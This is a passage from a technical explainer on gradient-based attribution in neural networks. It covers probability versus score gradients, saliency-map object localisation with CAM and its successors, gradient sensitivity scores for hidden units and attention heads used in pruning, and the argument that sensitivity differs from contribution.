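The probability gradient is the most informative version because it compares class c with every other class, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to one breed of dog, 0.4 to another, and zero to all other classes. A patch of fur raises both breeds' scores at a rate of 5. The ears raise the first breed's score at a rate of 1 and lower the second's at the same rate. The score gradient for the first breed is 5 at the fur and 1 at the ears. The probability gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 × (5 − 5) = 0 at the fur and 0.24 × (1 + 1) = 0.48 at the ears. The score map therefore highlights the fur, which is evidence for both breeds, while the probability map highlights the ears, which distinguish the first breed from the second.

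The formula also shows the main weakness of using the probability. The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − P_c, so every term in the sum goes to zero as P_c approaches 1. In the small network, with a second class whose score stays at 0, the input (6.5, 1) gives S = 10 and P ≈ 0.99995. The score gradient is (2, −4), the same as at (2, 1), but the probability gradient has shrunk from about (0.39, −0.79) to about (0.0001, −0.0002). This doesn't change the ranking of pixels within an image, because all of them are scaled by the same factor. However, it makes comparisons between images meaningless, because the most confident classifications get the smallest scores. When the confidence is extremely high, rounding errors can also distort the map.

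Another objection applies to the class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every class's score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so every probability stays the same for every input. The gradient of each score changes by ∇g, though, and g can be any function. In the small network at (2, 1), let g(x) = 4x2. The first class's score becomes 2x1 + 1 and the second's becomes 4x2. Their difference is still 2x1 − 4x2 + 1, so the first class still has a probability of 0.73. But the gradient of its score is now (2, 0), so x2, previously the more important input, appears not to matter. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own.

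Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added it to all the class scores. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. The heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner when computed from class scores, but did not change when computed from probabilities. They suggest that an attacker could alter a published network in this way to undermine trust in it, and that something similar might arise by accident, because further training would not remove the added term.

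An accident of this size seems unlikely to me because of how networks are trained. For the usual training error, −log P of the correct class, the derivative with respect to the score of class k is P_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weights across the classes. That average starts close to zero, since it is a mean over perhaps 1,000 small random numbers, and it stays there. Training therefore can't build up a large term in the last layer that all the scores share. The objection does prove that a score map depends on more than the network's predictions, and anyone who gets a network from an untrusted source can't rule out tampering. For ordinarily trained networks, the more realistic problem is the one with the two dogs, where a few similar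 classes share much of their evidence.

Several remedies remove the added function, because it cancels whenever one score is subtracted from another:

- **The difference between two scores**, S_c − S_k. This does not vanish at high confidence, but the user has to choose the rival class k.
- **The score minus the average score over all classes.** *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed an early form of this, on the grounds that a unit that contributes equally to every class score has no effect after the softmax. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend it when explaining scores in a classifier with a softmax. To find the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another, they subtract one class's pixel scores from the other's.
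- **The log-probability**, log P_c. Its gradient lacks the factor P_c, so it stays useful for improbable classes, but it still vanishes as P_c approaches 1.
- **The log-odds**, log(P_c/(1 − P_c)). Its gradient is ∇P_c divided by P_c(1 − P_c), which cancels the shrinkage at both ends. It equals ∇S_c minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, in which each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability.

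Wang and Wang proposed the last of these gradients in 2022 and called it "weighted contrast". Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Using nine ImageNet classifiers, they changed the pixels of each image slightly in the direction given by each kind of gradient. Following the plain score gradient raised the target class's score, while following the weighted contrast, or the difference from the strongest rival, raised its probability and the classifier's accuracy. Subtracting the average over all classes had almost the same effect as subtracting nothing, which fits the argument that a trained network's scores share little across *all* classes.

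The same team then looked at bird photographs for which a classifier's second most probable class had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second class and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second class had 29% of the two classes' combined probability. Its share rose to 46% when Grad-CAM was applied to the class score, and to 76% when it was applied to the probability. The plain score gradient is therefore the weaker guide for telling similar classes apart.

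Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities, but say the class score may do better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also tried log-probabilities and saw little difference in a few examples. On the evidence above, a score difference or the log-odds is the better quantity to differentiate when explaining why a network chose one class over another. The class score is still reasonable for finding what in the image supports a class, regardless of the other classes.

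Srinivas and Fleuret ask why saliency maps of ordinary networks look like the objects in the image if score gradients can be arbitrary. They propose that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what its classes look like. If exp(S_c) is read as an unnormalised probability density over images of class c, the gradient of S_c points towards images that are more typical of the class. To test this, they trained networks on small images from 100 classes with an extra term that pulls this implicit density towards the real distribution of images. The maps became more structured and did better in tests, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the match had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear saliency map may reveal much more about what a network has learned about how dogs look than about how it tells dogs from cats.

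### Finding objects with a saliency map

The ImageNet challenge had a localisation task, in which a program had to name the object in an image and draw a box around it. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps, although they had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes. Researchers call this weakly supervised localisation.

A saliency map is a scatter of bright points, often concentrated on the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. Drawing a box around the brightest points would cut off the rest of the dog. The authors therefore used the map only as a starting point for GraphCut, an existing algorithm that separates an object from its background by colour:

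1. Take the pixels whose saliency lies above the 95% quantile of the image, and fit a model of the object's colours to them.
2. Take the pixels below the 30% quantile, and fit a model of the background's colours to those.
3. Run GraphCut, which assigns every pixel to the object or the background.
4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw the smallest box that contains it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five best guesses. The challenge counted an image as correct if at least one of the five had the right class and an accurate enough box. Under the standard rule, a box is accurate enough if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

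The method had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% on the test images, compared with 29.9% for the challenge winner, which was trained on bounding boxes. The group's 2012 entry, a fully supervised system with hand-designed features, had an error of 50.0% on the same data set.

It is impressive that a by-product of classification beat a system built for localisation. But the comparison with the 2012 entry is hard to interpret, because the localisation error also counts images where the class is wrong, and convolutional networks were much better at classifying objects than earlier systems. According to Zeiler and Fergus, the best convolutional network had a classification error of 16.4% in the 2012 challenge, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Better classification alone could therefore explain the 3.6-point lead in localisation. GraphCut also contributed to the result, and Simonyan, Vedaldi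 and Zisserman did not report how well it would do from a simpler starting point than the saliency map, such as the middle of the image.

The 46.4% error counts an image as wrong if either the class or the box is wrong. The network's five guesses included the right class for 82.3% of the validation images. If the test images were about as hard, its boxes were right for 53.6/82.3, or 65%, of the images that it had classified correctly. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that a blob in the centre of every image, with no network at all, yields an accurate box for 52.5% of ImageNet images if one picks the best size for the box, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. So the saliency maps and GraphCut together gave some information about where the object was, but less than an error of 46.4% in a task with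 1,000 classes might suggest.

### Localisation from labels after 2013

Two years later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found a better map. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, requires a network in which the last convolutional layer leads almost directly to the class scores. The network adds up each feature map over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the totals:

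S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y)

where f_k(x, y) is the activation of feature map k at position (x, y) and w_k is its weight for class c. Swapping the two sums splits the score exactly into one contribution per position, and these contributions form the map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The weight w_k is the derivative of the class score with respect to f_k(x, y), so CAM is also a gradient method, but it works at a hidden layer, multiplies each unit's sensitivity by its activation, and adds up the results at each position. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 positions in the authors' two best networks, and they enlarge it to the size of the image. To get a box, they keep the positions above 20% of the maximum and take the largest connected piece.

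On the challenge's test images, CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes, against 46.4% for the saliency maps. Zhou and colleagues also ran the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues on newer networks. Dividing their localisation accuracies by the classification accuracies of the same networks gives the share of correctly classified validation images that also had a correct box:

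| Network | Gradient with respect to pixels | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59% | 65% |
| VGGnet | 55% | 62% |
| GoogLeNet | 56% | 66% |

CAM requires changes to the last layers, so the networks in the two columns differ, but the difference in results is consistent. The pixel gradients were only a few points better than the central blob, and they did no better on the two stronger classifiers than on AlexNet.

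Many later methods tried to improve on CAM, mostly by forcing the network to use more of the object than its most distinctive part. Published accuracy on ImageNet, which requires the first guess to have both the right class and the right box, rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. Choe and colleagues showed that this progress was largely an illusion. Researchers had tuned the methods' settings on images with boxes, which the task is supposed to forbid. Some methods had also gained from a better threshold for turning a map into a box, not from a better map.

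Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods on three data sets and three network designs. They tuned every method on the same small set of images with boxes or outlines, trying 30 random settings for each, and scored the maps at their best threshold. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best later method averaged 64.0%. A simple localiser trained directly on the tuning images, ten per class for ImageNet, averaged 75.7%. Training on the boxes is therefore the better choice when even a few per class are available.

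Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman also explain why labels alone are not enough to locate an object. Photographs labelled "duck" nearly always contain water and often do not show the duck's feet. Water is then better evidence for the label than feet are, so even a perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates "duck" will rank the water above the feet. No threshold on such a map can include the feet and leave out the water. This also limits the use of localisation as a test of a relevance score, because a map that correctly shows a classifier's reliance on water will score worse for doing so.

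Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested the plain pixel gradient in the journal version of *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, using a data set with exact outlines of the objects. After heavy blurring, the gradient maps scored 54.8 on a measure of how well they rank object pixels above background pixels. This was better than guessing with the central blob (46.7) but worse than CAM (60.5). Guided backpropagation scored 54.2.

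Researchers still rely on boxes for tuning. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that performance drops significantly when they select models by class labels alone and set thresholds from the image itself. It proposes replacing human-drawn boxes with rough ones from existing object-proposal programs, which gave comparable results.

CAM built on class scores is also open to the added-function objection. Oh and Noh (2025) address this in *Beyond Softmax* by training a second set of outputs, each making a separate yes-or-no decision about one class. A term added to all of these outputs would change their predictions, so it can't go undetected. With ordinary CAM, the change improved first-guess localisation on ImageNet by 0.01 to 1.95 percentage points, depending on the network. With Grad-CAM, one network gained 7.6 points and two others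 lost slightly less than one. These mixed results suggest that shared terms in the scores are usually not what limits localisation.

*Region-CAM* (2025), a recent refinement of CAM, reaches 51.7% first-guess localisation accuracy on ImageNet, 4.5 points above an earlier variant designed for the task. Choe and colleagues had already obtained 51.8% from ordinary CAM with a well-tuned network, although with a more favourable choice of threshold.

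Larger gains have come from better networks and from no longer using one map for both purposes. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains fewer than 800,000 new parameters on top. One part classifies the object, and another assigns each patch of the image to the object, the background or an ambiguous third region. Its top-5 localisation accuracy on ImageNet is 75.6%, against 54.9% for CAM on an older network. Accuracy is 69.1% when a transformer trained on ImageNet labels replaces DINOv2, so DINOv2's features account for a good part of the gain.

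| Source | Method | Trained on boxes | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | Their 2012 entry, hand-designed features | Yes | 50.0% |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Saliency maps with GraphCut | No | 46.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | CAM on GoogLeNet | No | 42.9% |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Winner of the 2013 challenge | Yes | 29.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Supervised GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
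| Sabaghi and Oramas | TriLite, on validation images | No | 24.4% |

Localisation trained only on image labels has overtaken the supervised systems of 2013 and 2014, but it no longer relies on explanations of the classifier. TriLite's map comes from a component trained to separate objects from backgrounds, and the classifier does not use this map. The map can therefore outline a duck perfectly even when the classifier relies on the water to identify it.

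## Sensitivity scores for hidden units and why they are used

Apart from CAM, the methods described so far score pixels or other input features. The backward pass that scores the pixels also gives a derivative at each hidden unit. Researchers use these derivatives to decide which units to delete from a network and to find the units that contribute to a particular behaviour.

### Two derivatives that share a name

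The phrase "the sensitivity of a hidden unit" can mean two different things. Let a_j be the activation of hidden unit j.

- ∂S_c/∂a_j is the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit. It shows whether the unit matters to the output.
- ∂a_j/∂x_i is the derivative of the unit with respect to an input. It shows what the unit responds to.

Below, "sensitivity" means ∂S_c/∂a_j, and "response" means ∂a_j/∂x_i. *Captum*, a software library for explaining neural networks (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), makes the same distinction. Its "layer attribution" methods score hidden units by their effect on the output, and its "neuron attribution" methods score inputs by their effect on one hidden unit.

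The chain rule joins the two derivatives into the input gradient:

∂S_c/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂S_c/∂a_j)·(∂a_j/∂x_i)

The sum runs over all the units in one layer, provided that every route from the input to the output passes through that layer. In the small network from the first section, at x = (2, 1), the terms are:

| Unit | Sensitivity of S to the unit | Response to (x1, x2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
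| h1 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| h2 | −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| h3 | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (2, −4) |

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) builds on this identity to calculate how much of each pixel's score passes through a given hidden unit. The table shows why one derivative can't replace the other. S has a sensitivity of 2 to h3, but slight changes to the input have no effect on h3. Conversely, a unit sometimes responds strongly to something in the image but barely affects the output.

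A hidden unit's response to the inputs is useful when the inputs have a clear meaning. In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate a yeast cell simulation that takes hours to run on a supercomputer. The network takes the simulation's 35 parameters and predicts the concentration of a protein at 400 points around the cell membrane. The squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters show which parameters matter in each region of the membrane. The researchers also looked for patterns in the weights from the last hidden layer to the outputs. When they found an interesting pattern, they plotted how strongly the corresponding hidden unit responds to each parameter.

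Neither of the two founding papers scored hidden units. Simonyan and colleagues remark that gradient methods can visualise "activities in any layer", but they mean starting the backward pass at a hidden unit instead of a class score, which makes the hidden unit the response being differentiated. The sensitivity ∂S_c/∂a_j appears in their equations only as an intermediate step. Their paper therefore shows how to compute sensitivities for hidden units, but offers no evidence that a unit with a large sensitivity is important.

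### Before or after the ReLU

One can differentiate with respect to either of two values at a hidden unit, the weighted sum z_j that goes into the ReLU or the activation a_j that comes out. The backward rule for the ReLU makes the two derivatives equal if z_j is positive and makes the derivative with respect to z_j zero otherwise. For the small network's hidden units, the derivatives are (3, −1, 2) with respect to the activations and (3, −1, 0) with respect to the weighted sums.

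The two versions disagree only about inactive units such as h3, and the better choice depends on the kind of change being studied. The derivative after the ReLU describes the effect of raising the activation directly, for instance by adding a number to it while the network runs, while the derivative before the ReLU describes the effect of a change in the unit's inputs. The sum at h3 is −1, so it would have to rise by more than 1 to have any effect. In common software, the ReLU is a separate layer, so the gradient "at a convolutional layer" is usually the one before the ReLU, and two people who think they are computing the same score can easily get different results.

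Anyone defining a sensitivity score must also choose between the signed value, the absolute value and the square. Absolute values and squares rank single units identically but can rank groups differently. If one pair of units has sensitivities of 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the second pair has the larger sum of absolute values (4 against 3), but the first has the larger sum of squares (9 against 8).

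A unit's sensitivity also depends on which output is chosen. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for large language models by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), allows a class score, a difference between scores or the training loss. Researchers who prune networks usually choose the loss because they want to preserve accuracy on every class. Using the loss requires the correct label for each example and reverses the sign of the sensitivity, since a unit that raises the correct class's score lowers the loss.

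### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure

Researchers scored hidden units with derivatives long before they made saliency maps for photographs. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed training a network with more units than it needs and then removing the least relevant ones. They considered judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights, but saw several problems. The effects of large weights may cancel, the units they feed into may be so close to saturation that they hardly react, or the unit's own activation may be so nearly constant that a bias could replace it.

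What they wanted to know was how much worse the network does without the unit. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the error on the training set. Measuring this directly takes a complete pass through the training set for every unit, so they looked for an approximation.

They attached an imaginary gate α_i to each unit, so that later units receive α_i·a_i instead of a_i. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is, and a gate of 0 removes it. The relevance is then the error at α_i = 0 minus the error at α_i = 1. If the error were a straight line between those two points, its slope would be the derivative ∂E/∂α_i at α_i = 1. Moving from 1 to 0 is a change of −1, so

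ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i, taken at α_i = 1

The gates always stay at 1, so the program doesn't need them. To compute the derivative, write u_i = α_i·a_i for the gated activation. The chain rule gives ∂E/∂α_i = (∂E/∂u_i)·a_i, and u_i equals a_i when the gate is 1. Therefore

ρ_i ≈ −a_i·(∂E/∂a_i)

Removing hidden unit i, by setting its activation a_i to zero, raises the error E by about −a_i·(∂E/∂a_i), which is minus the unit's gradient × activation. If a class score S_c replaces the error, the sign changes because the measure is now how much the score falls, which is about a_i·(∂S_c/∂a_i). The value for a whole training set is the sum of the values for its examples.

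The straight-line assumption is crude. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's examples, the most relevant input had a true relevance of 5.36 but an estimated relevance of 0.46, although it ranked first by a wide margin on both measures. The estimates also fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, weighting its previous value by 0.8 and the new estimate by 0.2.

Their test on hidden units used a task with a rule and an exception. The network had four inputs, A to D, each either on or off. The rule was that the output should be on whenever A and B were both on, and the exception was that it should also be on when all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, the network learned to handle the rule with one and the exception with the other. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and the exception unit for one, so a good measure should rank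 the rule unit first. The relevance measure did, averaging 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit over 100 training runs.

This result depended on which error they used to compute relevance. They trained the network with the usual squared error but computed relevance with the absolute difference between the output and its target. When they used the squared error for both, the order reversed, with the rule unit scoring 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033.

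The derivative of a squared error is proportional to the error, so patterns that the network has already learned have almost no weight. Suppose that the output misses its target by 0.01 on each of the fifteen ordinary patterns and by 0.2 on the exception, which the network always learns last. The derivative of the squared error is twice the miss, so the fifteen patterns have a combined weight of 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, while the exception alone has a weight of 0.4. If the error is measured as the absolute difference instead, every pattern has a weight of 1.

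Modern classifiers have a similar problem because the derivative of the usual training loss, −log P of the correct class, shrinks to zero as P approaches 1. Unit scores based on that loss therefore mostly reflect the examples on which the network is wrong or unsure, and can understate the importance of a unit that reliably handles the easy cases.

Mozer and Smolensky also wanted networks that learn more reliably. In one task, two of the inputs determined which of four other inputs the network had to copy to its output. Networks that started with 4 hidden units failed to learn this in 17% of runs, while networks that started with 8 and had the 4 least relevant removed never failed. In 1991, Segee and Carter confirmed in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* that the estimate correlates well with a unit's true relevance, but they found that the size of the unit's weights predicts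 relevance about as well. A unit could in theory have large weights and little relevance, but they did not see this in practice.

### Sensitivity and gradient × activation

The small network shows how the two scores can differ. Its output at (2, 1) is S = 1.

| Unit | Activation | Sensitivity | Gradient × activation | Drop in S when the unit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
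| h2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| h3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing h2 raises S from 1 to 3, so the drop is negative. S is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so the straight-line assumption holds and gradient × activation predicts all three drops exactly. In a deeper network, the prediction is only approximate because there are more ReLUs between the unit and the output.

Ranking units by the size of their sensitivity puts the silent unit h3 ahead of h2, although removing h3 changes nothing. The sensitivity still correctly measures what would happen if something switched h3 on, which is that S would rise by 2 for every unit of activation at h3. That is useful to someone who plans to change activations, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at S = 1.

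Gradient × activation also gives the same score before and after a ReLU. When the unit is active, the two values and their derivatives are the same, and when it isn't, both products are zero. This is not true of every nonlinear function. A sigmoid unit with a weighted sum of 2 has an activation of 0.88 and a slope of 0.105. If the output's derivative with respect to the activation is 1, the product is 0.88 after the sigmoid and 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 before it.

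Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the same score from a Taylor expansion. With C for the loss, the expansion for setting an activation a to zero is

C(a = 0) ≈ C(a) − a·(∂C/∂a)

Molchanov and colleagues used the absolute value of the last term as the unit's importance. The expansion leaves out a remainder, which is half the second derivative, evaluated somewhere between 0 and a, times a². They ignored it mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected ReLUs to keep it small. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) points out that the same formula with weights in place of activations gives SNIP, a well-known score for pruning weights.

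### The scale of a hidden unit

Sensitivity has a further weakness for hidden units that it does not have for pixels. Suppose we multiply the weights and bias of h2 by 10, so that h2 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10), and divide its outgoing weight by 10, from −1 to −0.1. At (2, 1), the activation of h2 rises from 2 to 20, but its effect on S is still −0.1 × 20 = −2. The network's output is unchanged for every input, because multiplying the sum by a positive number before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying the activation afterwards.

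The sensitivity of S to h2, however, has shrunk from −1 to −0.1. A factor of 1,000 would make it negligible, and a factor of 0.01 would make h2 the highest-ranked unit in the network. A ranking of hidden units by sensitivity therefore depends partly on a scale that doesn't affect what the network computes. Gradient × activation is still −2, and the input gradient doesn't change either, because the response of h2 to each input has grown from 1 to 10.

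*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) scores each weight and bias by its value times its derivative. It proves that, for a ReLU unit, the scores of the incoming weights and bias add up to the same total as the scores of the outgoing weights. This total equals the unit's gradient × activation. In the original small network, the incoming weights of h2 have scores of −2 and −1 and its bias has a score of 1, for a total of −2, which is also the score of its single outgoing weight. Rescaling the unit multiplies each of these parameters by some factor and divides its derivative by the same factor, so the scores don't change.

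The problem resembles the one with kilograms and grams in a linear model, for which Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs. For hidden units, one could similarly multiply each sensitivity by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over the data. Many networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes the scale less arbitrary because, for each unit, the penalty is smallest at one particular balance between incoming and outgoing weights. But this balance differs from unit to unit, so the sensitivities are still not directly comparable.

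### Scoring feature maps and attention heads

Researchers often want a score for a larger part than a single unit. In a convolutional network, the natural choice is a feature map, since all of its units share one filter. There are several ways to combine the units' derivatives, each of which corresponds to a different change to the map. Take a map with only two positions, activations of 4 and 1, and sensitivities of 1 and −2:

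| Score for the map | Value | Change that it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the sensitivities | −1 | Both activations rise by the same small amount |
| Sum of their absolute values | 3 | Both move by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the score |
| Length of the gradient | 2.24 | The activations move together in the direction of steepest ascent |
| Sum of gradient × activation | 2 | Both activations grow by the same small percentage |

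The sum of the sensitivities is negative and the sum of gradient × activation is positive, so even the direction of the map's estimated effect depends on which sum is used. The sum of gradient × activation is the right one for estimating what would happen without the map, because removing the map shrinks all its activations by the same percentage. The terms must keep their signs when they are added, because positive and negative effects within the map would cancel if the whole map were removed.

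According to *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), Liu and Wu prune networks by the mean gradient of each feature map. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the scores of a filter's units. Molchanov and colleagues average gradient × activation over each feature map and then take the absolute value. They also divide each map's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, because the scale of raw scores varies with layer depth. This makes maps from different layers easier to compare, but it discards real differences between layers. In a layer with two maps, scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04.

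The same question arises for tokens in language models, the words or pieces of words that make up a text. A unit in a transformer, the usual design for language models, has a separate activation at each token. Transformers also contain attention heads, which carry information between tokens and output a list of numbers at each token. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored heads the way Mozer and Smolensky scored units. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and differentiated the loss with respect to the gate, which gives gradient × activation summed over all the numbers in the head's output. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) applies this score to transformers that process tables, and recomputes it at every training epoch to track how the heads' importance changes.

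Summing over tokens gives one score for how much a head matters to a text as a whole, but a head that raises the score at one token and lowers it equally at another gets a total of zero. Keeping the tokens separate shows where in the text the head matters.

### Averaging over a data set

Deleting a unit affects the network's response to every input, so pruning needs an average over many examples. Averaging the signed values of gradient × activation fails in a trained network. Changing a unit's gate has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by the same factor. At a minimum of the training loss, small changes to the weights don't change the average loss to first order, so the average derivative with respect to the gate is zero for every unit, important or not. This is another reason Mozer and Smolensky needed a different error function from the one used in training.

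The usual remedy is to take the absolute value for each example before averaging. Molchanov and colleagues argue that this measures how much the values vary between examples. If the values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. If a program sums the values over a batch of examples before taking the absolute value, much of the cancellation returns.

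Averaging absolute values also changes what the score means. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. The head's average absolute score is 0.3, although the network would do equally well on average without it. The score measures how much the head affects the predictions, including effects that make them worse. Zhang and colleagues list both the signed and the absolute average as common choices. The signed average can still be useful for a class score, which need not be at a minimum.

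*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) bounds the rise in average loss from removing several heads at once. The rise is at most the sum of the removed heads' average absolute scores plus a term that grows with the squared size of the heads' outputs and with the curvature of the loss. Low scores therefore guarantee a small rise only if this second term is also small.

### Why researchers use gradients to score units

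Sensitivity scores are used mainly because they take less computation than removing each unit in turn, which requires one run of the network per unit. A single forward and backward pass scores all the units. VGG-16, the image classifier that Molchanov and colleagues pruned, has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, so removing each one in turn would take 4,224 runs for every example, and trying every combination would take 2^4224. Baydin and colleagues estimate that a gradient takes about as much computation as two to three runs, so scoring the maps with a gradient takes less than a thousandth of the computation of removing them one by one. The difference is even larger for individual units, because each map contains many of them.

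Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the speed of removal and gradient methods for scoring input features. On one graphics processor, scoring a single image for the classifier VGG19 took 140 seconds by removing features and 42 seconds with integrated gradients, which averaged gradients at 2,990 points between a baseline and the image. At that rate, a single gradient would take about 0.014 seconds. Gradients also take less time to compute than second derivatives. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, scoring units with the second derivatives from *Optimal Brain Damage* took 30 times as long as gradient × activation, although they say a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

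This advantage depends on the number of outputs of interest, because a backward pass covers only one output, whereas one run without a unit shows the effect on every class. Gradients therefore take less computation when there are many more units than outputs of interest, which is usually the case. The argument also applies only to the sensitivity ∂S_c/∂a_j. Finding how every hidden unit responds to every input would require a separate backward pass for each unit. In the yeast network, nudging each of the 35 parameters in turn and recording the changes in all the hidden units would take less computation.

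Gradients can also be computed for any differentiable network without changing its architecture or doing extra training. CAM requires particular final layers, and probing, another common way to study hidden units, trains a second model on labelled examples to see what information the activations contain.

Sensitivity also does not require a baseline, the reference value that stands for a feature or unit being absent. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that the results of several other methods, including ablation, depend on choosing it well. Gradient × activation, unlike plain sensitivity, does assume a baseline of zero, since it estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. For a different baseline b, the estimate is (a − b)·(∂S_c/∂a). Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU unit whose activation is often zero, but it is less natural for a unit whose activation is always close to 5, because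 zero would be far outside the range that the rest of the network normally receives.

Finally, the first-order approximation that justifies saliency maps also holds for hidden units. When an activation changes by a small amount d, the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to d² in a smooth network. In a ReLU network, the error is zero until the change switches some later unit on or off. No other score can be more accurate for very small changes. But removing a unit is rarely a small change, and this guarantee does not apply to large ones.

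For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend gradients for an initial search in large language models, which have too many units to remove each one in turn. Researchers rank the units by gradient, then test the top candidates by changing or removing them. In one example from the survey, Shi and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the units that process information in the prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Adjusting the strength of those units made the model's answers follow the prompt more closely.

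## Why sensitivity is not contribution

The main objection to using sensitivity as a relevance score for pixels also comes from the difference between small and large changes. A derivative measures how much the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel, but someone who asks why a network labelled an image "car" wants to know which pixels produced the high score.

### "A car" and "more of a car"

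Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, stated the objection early. Strictly speaking, they write, partial derivatives do not explain "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image". They show what change would make the image belong more or less to the category. Montavon and colleagues put the point into a formula. If the relevance score of pixel i is its squared sensitivity, the scores add up to

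Σ_i (∂f/∂xi)² = ‖∇f‖²

which is the squared length of the gradient. The scores therefore divide up the output's local rate of change, and the output itself does not appear in them. For the small network at (2, 1), the squared sensitivities are 4 and 16. They add up to 20, while the class score S is 1. Adding 100 to S for every input would leave both scores as they are.

Even a linear model without a bias, f = Σ_i wi·xi, shows the difference. The natural contribution of pixel i is the term wi·xi, but its squared sensitivity is wi², which doesn't depend on the pixel's value. A feature absent from the image can therefore have the highest sensitivity. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter in which parts of the empty street had large sensitivities. The empty street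 is hardly evidence of a scooter, but painting motorbike-like shapes onto it would raise the class score.

These critics were promoting a rival method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to develop.

### In defence of the gradient

It is legitimate to ask what would make an image more or less of a car, and Baehrens and colleagues asked a similar question with their explanation vectors. Their main application was drug discovery, where chemists regularly decide how to modify a promising compound. A chemist who wants to make a compound less toxic needs to know what a change would do, and dividing the current prediction among the compound's features would not help much.

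Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two questions as separate tasks, which they call local and global attribution. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

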